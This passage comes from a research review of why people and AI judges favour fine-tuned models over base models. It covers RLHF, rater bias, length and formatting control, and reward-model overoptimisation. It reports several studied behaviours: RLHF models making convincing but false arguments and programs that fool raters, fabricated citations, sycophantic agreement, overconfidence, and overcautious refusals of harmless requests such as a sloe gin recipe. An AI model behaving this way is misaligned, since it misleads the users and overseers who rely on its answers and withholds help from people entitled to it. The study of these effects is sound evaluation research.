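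RLHF raised the share of answers that people accepted by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share that were actually correct hardly changed. The researchers then looked only at questions that both versions had got wrong:

| Task and training reward | Wrong SFT answers accepted | Wrong RLHF answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
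| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These raters judged one answer at a time, but the figures give a rough idea of how a head-to-head test would turn out. Suppose a rater picks the only answer that seems correct, and chooses at random if both or neither seem correct. The RLHF model would then win 59–62% of comparisons in which both answers were wrong, a lead of about 64 to 85 Elo points that reflects no improvement in accuracy.

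Raters spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't simply trying less hard. The RLHF programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote despite failing most of the official ones. In the reading task, the SFT model's false evidence was sometimes nonsense, while the RLHF model invented believable quotations and statistics.

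*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that flaws in the training setup produced this result. During RLHF, the reading model saw too short an extract from each passage to work out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

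This is a serious objection to treating the experiment as typical of RLHF, but it doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more of these models' errors, because the raters did have the passages. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation and retrained only one of the three models. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the prompts, but didn't test whether fixing this changed the result. The original study therefore shows that training against a reward that can't detect errors can produce more convincing errors, but how often ordinary RLHF does this remains unclear.

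### Links and citations

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The workers still often preferred answers with dead links, which are about the easiest falsehood to detect, since one click is enough to test a link.

Later votes suggest that citations attract people even when they don't support the text. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search, and voters preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an automated check sorted the citations by whether they supported the claim beside them. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. An increase of one unit on the study's scale in either kind would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. These are correlations,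 and voters may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

Researchers judging answers about their own kind of work seem harder to impress with citations. According to *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, its expert voters clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, adjusting for length and content. An answer whose lead in citations was one standard deviation larger was 3.5 points less likely to win. Citing a wider variety of sources raised its chances by 1.8 points.

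Citations matter for this report's comparison because base models rarely supply them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to three base models and nine fine-tuned versions of them. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, an estimated 0.8% of the base models' answers contained a false one, compared with 73.7% of the fine-tuned models' answers. A citation counted as false if the source was invented or didn't support the claim. The base models' rate was low because they mostly ignored the request, not because they were more careful. Across all the prompts in the study, the base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers and the final version in 76.3%.

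Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed or the answers helped. It scored the fine-tuned models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 was about the same. No people took part in Naboulsi's test, so the 86% shows how large the effect could be if a rater counted citations and ignored everything else.

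### Four causes of rater bias

Some raters don't have enough time to check the answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read only about a fifth of a passage in the three minutes allowed. Most raters used all their time, so greater effort wouldn't have solved the problem.

Some raters could check an answer's facts but have a financial reason not to. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to examine two answers for errors, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so the median time per pair must have been under three minutes. The instructions told workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but every minute they spent checking lowered their hourly pay. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on a site where they could pay by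 the hour. Even so, about 80% of their data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers were faster and were usually paid by the task.

Raters may also understand an answer well but value a quality other than helpfulness. West and Potts's raters, for example, tended to prefer pleasant poems to original ones. More time or better pay wouldn't change such a vote, and the vote is a mistake only if the tester asked about a different quality.

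Finally, raters' preferences may differ from those of the model's users. Bai and colleagues invited workers based in the United States and relied heavily on about 20 of them. Such a group can agree with each other and check every fact but still favour a tone or level of detail that users elsewhere dislike.

These causes can look identical in the votes. A rater might prefer an answer with a dead link because they were in a hurry, had no access to the web, or like sources and assume they work. Testers can check by telling the rater that the link is dead and asking for a second vote. If the vote changes, the rater lacked information; otherwise, they probably preferred the answer for another reason.

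### Which biases widen the gap

Most of these biases probably favour the fine-tuned model, but researchers have rarely tested this against a base model:

| What affects the vote | Likely effect on the fine-tuned model's lead | Evidence for the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Widens it, unless the model often hedges or refuses | Inferred from fine-tuned models with different base models |
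| Agreement with the user | Widens it slightly | Inferred from votes on fine-tuned models |
| Convincing errors | Widens it | Tested between SFT and RLHF, but disputed; inferred for base models |
| Unchecked citations | Widens it | Inferred from votes and from how often each model cites |
| Pleasantness over originality | Widens it when the user wants originality | Tested with a base model in one very small study |
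| Random clicking | Narrows it | Follows from the arithmetic of win rates |
| Raters unlike the users | Could do either | Not tested |

Hurried raters can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. If they click without reading, as some of Askell and colleagues' contractors may have done, they pull the win rate towards 50%. Raters who skim can widen the measured gap, because they still notice when a base model rambles or fails to answer but may miss a factual error in a fluent reply.

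The effect of confidence is harder to predict. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models when raters gave them the same quality scores. But the models had different base models and training data, so RLHF may not be the reason. Llama 2 Chat could also be very timid. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal and suggested unspecified alternatives. A base model that continued with a recipe would have been more helpful.

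It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from fine-tuning. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, Sharma and colleagues found signs of both behaviors before this stage, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

Formatting may matter less to people than to automated judges. Soumik had two people compare 30 pairs of answers, each pair containing one answer with Markdown formatting and one in plain prose. They chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, but the sample is too small to distinguish this from an even split. Four of five language-model judges chose the formatted answer almost every time. A fine-tuned model that formats its answers heavily could therefore gain much more from an automated judge than from human raters.

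### What remedies achieve

Expert raters can help a lot with accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues carefully checked ordinary answers themselves, they found factual errors nearly five times as often as crowdworkers did. The expert voters on scientific questions also treated citations very differently from the public on Search Arena, although the two sites had different questions and models. But in Wen and colleagues' study, even experienced programmers, given up to ten minutes, still accepted almost half of the RLHF model's wrong programs.

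None of these experiments varied only the time limit, so the effect of the obvious remedy, more time for fact-checking, is unknown. Encouraging raters to check answers seems to do little by itself. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could search the web but still missed most errors. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but they still accepted more than 40% of the SFT models' wrong answers.

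Taking a majority vote helps only if most raters notice the error, because extra votes reduce random disagreement but strengthen a bias that most raters share. If each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of choosing the accurate answer, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. If a persuasive error lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

Asking raters about accuracy and style separately can reveal why an answer won, but raters don't judge the two fully independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong prompt. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the prompt. Disliking the answer apparently led them to find other faults in it.

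In the same study, almost every kind of error affected the overall score more when raters had looked for errors first. This may be desirable in a test of careful judgement, but it makes the score a poorer guide to users' first impressions. Having different people look for errors and give the overall score avoids this conflict. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes half of such a design, in which raters are told to ignore correctness and judge qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with a person's way of working. Other raters could check the same answers for errors.

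Testers should also report results for each group of raters, because a combined figure could hide large differences. For invalid moral claims, the result was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This difference doesn't measure the effect of raters' nationality or background, because the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters but didn't test how much this would help. Reporting by group requires more votes, because if raters are split into four equal groups, each group's result has about twice the margin of error of the whole test.

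### When style is part of helpfulness

A common reply to these studies is that users want more than correct information. A clear, friendly answer is easier to use than a clumsy one with the same facts, and someone describing a bad day may want sympathy. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant. When experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. In some of those disagreements, the user probably knew better.

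If people find a fine-tuned model's answers easier to follow, fine-tuning has made it more helpful, which is a good reason not to remove every effect of style from a win rate. The argument is much weaker when the style works by giving the user a false belief. Someone who likes a numbered list will usually still like it after checking the facts, but few people would still value a citation after learning that the source doesn't exist.

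## How much of the gap is length

Fine-tuned models often write longer answers than the models they beat, and people and automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, so part of a win rate may come from length. Since 2020, researchers have tried to estimate how much, mostly by comparing fine-tuned models with each other. The effect of length is harder to estimate for base models, because their answers can be much too long or much too short for reasons unrelated to their content.

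### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained some summarization models with SFT alone and others with SFT followed by RLHF. Raters compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The 1.3B RLHF model won 61% of its comparisons, while an SFT-only model ten times larger won 43%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates imply that the small model would beat the large one about 67% of the time, a lead of 127 Elo points.

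The feedback-trained models had also learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra term:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + c × ln(length of A / length of B)

Because the formula uses the ratio of the lengths, doubling a summary from 12 tokens to 24 has the same effect as doubling it from 24 to 48. If both summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the difference between the models remains, which is the length-controlled result.

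Controlling for length lowered the 6.7B feedback-trained model's win rate against the human summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%, and its Elo lead fell from roughly 147 points to 108. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size. The feedback-trained model also did better than the SFT model at every summary length examined, so the evidence for the remaining gap doesn't come only from the regression.

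If length accounted for the same share of InstructGPT's lead over its SFT model, removing the effect of length would lower InstructGPT's win rate from 73.4% to about 66%. This is only an illustration, since customers' requests had no 48-token limit and varied much more than Reddit posts.

The third of the gap associated with length may not reflect a bias toward longer summaries. Raters also graded the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the feedback-trained models improved most on coverage. A summary that includes more of the important points will usually be longer, and the regression can't separate the effect of this added content from that of padding.

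### News summaries with a base model

In a rarer comparison from the same study, raters gave summaries of news articles a score out of seven. One of the models was a 6.7B base model with examples of good summaries in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had trained only on Reddit posts.

| 6.7B model | Average length in characters | Average grade | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
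| SFT model | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Feedback-trained model | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The feedback-trained model scored 0.65 points higher than the base model, and its summaries were 33 characters longer. If each added character raises the score as much as it does for the base model, the extra length accounts for 0.10 points, or 15% of the gap. At the feedback-trained model's rate, it accounts for 0.29 points, or 44%. The estimate depends on whether we imagine lengthening the base model's summaries or shortening the feedback-trained model's. The examples in the prompt probably also showed the base model roughly how long a summary should be, so the result is weak evidence about a base model prompted without them.

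Raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the news site's own highlights, by 6.23 to 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer. Using a regression, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that cutting them to the same length would lower their grade to 5.68, removing about 80% of the gap. They then read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which raters most clearly favoured the three sentences. In 13 of these the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 the highlights added information that wasn't in the article. Much of the difference that the regression attributed to length may therefore have been due to content.

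### How much reinforcement learning gains from length

Singhal et al. (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained SFT versions of Llama 7B against reward models built from three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains automatically generated preferences about dialogue.

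The researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured the change in average reward after reinforcement learning within each bin, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If longer answers were the only reason for the improvement, answers of similar length would show no gain.

| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Total reward gain | Share of gain at similar length |
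|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because the WebGPT answers had become so much longer that few bins contained many answers from both models. When Singhal and colleagues used a stronger penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, the answers averaged only 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%. The table also measures reward rather than human preference, so a reward model that overvalues length will make length look more important than it is to people.

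A second experiment rewarded the models only for approaching a target length. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters preferred the resulting answers over the SFT model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack, and 64% on RLCD. The rates for ordinary RLHF were about the same, at 58%, 58%, and 63%.

The answer lengths complicate this apparently strong evidence that RLHF had mostly taught the models to write more. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than the SFT model and about half as many as the ordinary RLHF model. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, so extra length alone was evidently not enough to win.

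Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model discouraged repetition and led the model to add description instead. Without that penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens but their win rate was only 53%. A crude reward for length can apparently improve answers in other ways, so a win rate similar to that of ordinary RLHF doesn't prove that ordinary RLHF only made answers longer.

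The experiments also show that a mild preference for length can become a strong one in a reward model. The longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

Balancing the Stack data so that it didn't favor longer answers produced a model whose answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's. The simulated raters preferred it to the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing the data removed little of the reward model's correlation with length, and the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve answers without making them longer, but removing the preference for length from the data doesn't reliably achieve this.

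### The terms in length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's ordinary win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Dubois and colleagues correct it with a regression whose length term is more elaborate than Stiennon and colleagues':

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

- The model term is θ(model) − θ(opponent), the model's general advantage or disadvantage.
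- The length term is φ × tanh(d/SD). Here d is the model's answer length minus the opponent's, SD is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
- The instruction term is (ψ(model) − ψ(opponent)) × γ, where γ measures how difficult the instruction is for the opponent. The ψ values allow the two models to respond differently to difficulty.

The tanh function is 0 when the lengths are equal and levels off at 1 or −1 as the difference grows. An answer that is longer by one standard deviation gets 0.76 and one that is longer by two gets 0.96, so the formula assumes that making an already long answer longer has little further effect.

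Suppose the model term is 0.4, φ is 0.6, the instruction term is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.457. The total is 0.857, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero reduces the total to 0.4 and the chance of winning to 60%. Length control sets this term to zero for all 805 instructions and averages the resulting chances.

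Dubois and colleagues chose the formula partly so that the corrected figure would still behave like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and A's win rate against B and B's win rate against A add up to 100%. They also fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, using difficulty values estimated once from the whole leaderboard, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

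### Asking one model for shorter or longer answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran the same models twice, instructing them once to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information and once to include as much detail as possible. The Elo columns below show the difference between the concise and detailed versions.

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to detailed | Elo change | Controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Elo change |
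|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 313 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 68 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 201 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 116 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7% to 24.6% | 125 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 2 |

Before length control, changing one sentence in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt changed its result by about as much as InstructGPT's whole lead over GPT-3. The two figures come from different evaluators and prompts, but they show how misleading an uncorrected judge can be. Length control removed most of the change for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but less than half for Claude 2.1.

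The remaining change doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because asking for a concise answer can make a model leave out something useful, and a fair score should then fall. The test has no independent measure of how good the concise and detailed answers were, so it can't show how large the remaining change should be.

The same uncertainty applies to a later test in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits. When they varied the limits, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, a difference of about 54 Elo points. They concluded that developers could still raise the score by choosing the right length. That is true, but some answer lengths probably do suit the requests better than others.

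A developer could also exploit the correction by shortening bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless an answer was much better than the opponent's and about equally long. This gave an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. A regression without safeguards attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

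They also tried averaging the win rate on prompts where the model's answer was longer with the win rate on prompts where it was shorter. This method was much easier to game, and the same attack raised the score by 40.8 points. If one group contains only a few answers, those few make up half the result.

### Useful length and padding

Length control estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Whether that is the right thing to measure depends on what the extra words contain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) separates a judge's preference into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in the answer, which does. In the paper's experiments, length affected the verdict through the amount of information. Its alternative to regression, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer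 in the same length range.

Matching lengths avoids the need to predict how a judge would have evaluated answers that were never written. But it gives a model no credit for writing longer answers when requests need them. For someone planning a week in an unfamiliar city, a detailed itinerary may be more helpful than a brief one because it is longer.

Other requests need only a very short answer, and almost any extra length is a drawback. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts of this kind, such as a question about the capital of Australia or a request for a single shell command. They measured how many characters each model wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by about a factor of ten.

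AlpacaEval's regression estimates only one length coefficient, φ, for each model, so for the same difference in length it makes the same adjustment to an answer padded with facts about Canberra as to a travel plan with useful details. The adjustment could be right on average but wrong for most individual requests.

Another option is to tell the models how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. Each limit is the length of the shortest answer that any of three strong models gave without a limit. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares it with that shortest answer. The judge never sees the limit and may still prefer the longer of two answers within it. The test measures obedience to the limit as well as quality, and GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the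 limit 49.3% of the time.

### Base models that run on or stop early

The word-limit test included two base models without worked examples:

| Model | Average words | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 582 | 62.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1,935 | 71.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 145 | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

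The last column divides each model's win rate by the share of its answers that stayed within the limit. The base models almost always lost even when their answers stayed within the limit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models stayed within the limit on different prompts and some of the base models' short outputs may have stopped before answering, but excessive length alone can't explain a win rate below 2%.

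The average lengths also depend on the token limits the researchers set, which were 4,096 for the Llama 3 models and 2,048 for the Llama 2 models. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 1,935 words, which suggests that it often wrote until it reached the limit. A limit of 500 tokens would have made its answers much shorter but no more helpful.

This causes a problem for length control, which needs pairs with different relative lengths to learn how length affects the verdict. Suppose a fine-tuned model beats a base model 88% of the time, which is a log-odds lead of 2. If the base model always runs to a distant cutoff, the tanh part of the formula is close to −1 for every prompt. Leaving out the instruction term, the results show only that

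model term − φ = 2

Very different explanations fit this equation equally well:

| φ | What it means | Model term | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | The judge dislikes long answers | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | Length has no effect | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | The judge likes long answers | 3 | 95% |

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show how much of the gap is due to length. The penalty that keeps φ small would favour the middle row, so the length-controlled result would stay close to the ordinary one. A reader could mistake this for evidence that length didn't matter, when the data contained almost no information about its effect.

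Models that stop early create the same problem in reverse. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, Falcon 7B Instruct's answers averaged 478 characters, while GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 2,049. Length control raised Falcon's win rate from 2.1% to 4.0%, or about 115 Elo points. Because the averages differ so much, that increase probably depended heavily on the assumed shape of the length term and on a few pairs of answers with similar lengths. Falcon is fine-tuned, but adjusting the score of a base model that often stops after a few words would require the same kind of guess.

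Length-controlled win rates for plain base models, such as the 2.4% that Hewitt and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B, are therefore good evidence that the model did badly but weak evidence about how much length contributed. A fixed stopping rule would reduce the problem. Testers should also publish how many pairs have responses of similar length, and the win rate for those pairs. If there are only a few, the test can't separate length from the other differences.

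### Judges that differ about length

Length control has to estimate the direction of the bias as well as its size, because some newer scorers prefer shorter answers. Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new factual content. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one:

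| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, so Claude's preference for short answers may be due to chance, but its difference from Llama is much too large to be. Switching from one judge to the other could change how much a fine-tuned model that writes long answers appears to gain over its base model, even if both models' answers stayed the same.

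None of the judges chose by length alone. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could recognise missing content but differed in how they treated padding.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the November 2026 study of medical answers, still found a strong preference for length. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judge's ranking on single questions and 3.00 places in six-turn conversations. These estimates compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjust for each answer's position and the model that wrote it. They don't hold medical content fixed, so some of the longer answers may have deserved a better rank.

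### Reward models that overcorrect

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar split among reward models. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in the shorter version and 477 in the wordier one. A reward model with no length bias should choose either version over the wrong solution equally often.

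An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but usually chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer reward models, trained on data selected to prevent a preference for long answers, sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one.

The direction of the bias can also depend on how it is measured. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was among the newer models that overcorrected, yet its scores had a positive correlation of 0.267 with length on RewardBench 2. Longer answers in that benchmark may be better on average, so a raw correlation can't show whether a reward model rewards length itself.

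Fein and colleagues tried to correct length bias inside the reward models. For each model, they averaged the internal activations for wordy solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model calculated a score. This reduced the difference between the models' choices on wordy and concise solutions, whether a model had originally favoured length or penalised it. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

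### Formatting

Long answers often have more headings, lists and bold text, so a regression that includes only length may attribute some of the effect of formatting to length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced a control for both length and Markdown formatting in the human votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which changed the ranking of models. According to Arena, length had by far the largest effect of any feature in the regression.

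Later projects have added more controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that is based on users' choices in ordinary chats and adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds a control for positive tone. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational, so tone may be connected with quality in ways the regression doesn't capture. Controlling for formatting has the same problem as controlling for length, since a numbered list makes some instructions easier to follow.

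Soumik's judges also differed in how much they favoured Markdown over plain prose with the same content. Their bias scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude slightly preferred concise answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, so controlling only for length would miss most of its bias. Reward models can learn such preferences from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the training data towards a format was enough to create a significant bias.

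When one of the models is a base model, the two models' formatting may also overlap too little to control for. If the fine-tuned model uses headings in nearly every answer and the base model in almost none, the regression can't separate a preference for headings from a preference for the fine-tuned model.

### Correcting length can strengthen another bias

Developers can also correct for length during training by subtracting points from the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against a leading reward model with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each run four times.

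| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one by stated confidence | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Hedges make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model penalized for length can keep its score up by dropping the hedges.

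Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, since an overconfident answer can still be right. The penalty may also have made the model less likely to work through a question before answering. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the average length would have thought the correction had worked.

Tests on existing answers can also miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a correction that works, one that replaces the bias with another, and one that goes too far can produce identical results on a fixed set of answers, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. The difference appears only in the answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward. Of 30 published studies of such corrections, none reported enough about those answers to show that its correction had removed one bias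 without strengthening another.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval examines a trained model's new answers but reports only a win rate. If a judge mistakes confidence for competence, an overconfident model could still get a good length-controlled score. Publishing each model's answer length, stated confidence, agreement with users and factual accuracy beside its win rate would make this error easier to notice.

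Agreement with users can be related to answer length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Their length penalty did not significantly increase agreement, but the connection suggests a risk for evaluation too. If explaining why someone is wrong takes more words than agreeing, a length correction that treats those words as padding will favour the model that agrees.

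## Scores of models tuned to the scorer

Developers usually train a fine-tuned model to score well on some measure of helpfulness, or choose it from several versions because it scored well. They rarely do either for the base model. If evaluators then compare the two models using the same measure or a similar one, part of the fine-tuned model's lead will come from errors in the measure that training or selection has exploited.

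### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during fine-tuning, and people would prefer each of them to the base model exactly 85% of the time. The developer tests each version on a separate set of 200 comparisons. Each result has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so some versions will score above 85% by luck. The best of the 20 results will be nearly 90% on average. If the developer publishes only that result, it will show a lead of about 370 Elo points when the true lead is 301.

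If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected inflation is the standard error times a multiplier that grows with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Multiplier | Inflation with a standard error of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.6 points |

Collecting four times as many comparisons per version would halve the inflation. Having every version answer the same prompts also reduces it, because a favorable set of prompts then raises all of their scores.

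Versions normally differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true win rates vary as much as the errors do, that part is about half of the winner's lead over the average version. Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose among saved versions by win rate is still sensible, but the chosen version then needs a second test on new comparisons.

### Two reward models from one set of votes

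Reinforcement learning also selects, but among answers. It makes an answer more likely whenever the reward model gives it a high score, even when that score is wrong. To see how much this matters, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored the results with the other.

The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The extra points came from quirks that the held-out reward model, trained on different comparisons, didn't share. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. When the researchers trained small language models against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave those language models low scores.

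Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of very good answers in the training data. Choosing between good answers is also harder. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on answers from the early models but only 67% accurate on answers from the later RLHF models.

The split test probably understates the problem. Both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers, so both could have learned to reward a dead link, and their scores would still have agreed. The researchers acknowledge that the two may fail in the same ways. They also ran a stricter test, in which crowdworkers compared versions saved throughout training, including the starting model, and the crowdworkers' Elo scores didn't match the reward models' predictions.

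Training can also push one quality too far while another still has room to improve. Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

### Distance from the starting model

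Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of ln(P_tuned(answer) / P_start(answer)), over answers the tuned model writes

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the tuned model always gives an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

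Picking the highest-scoring of n answers also moves the output away from the starting model, by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Bai and colleagues found that for much of RLHF training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change to a model shifts its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

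### The 2022 scaling laws

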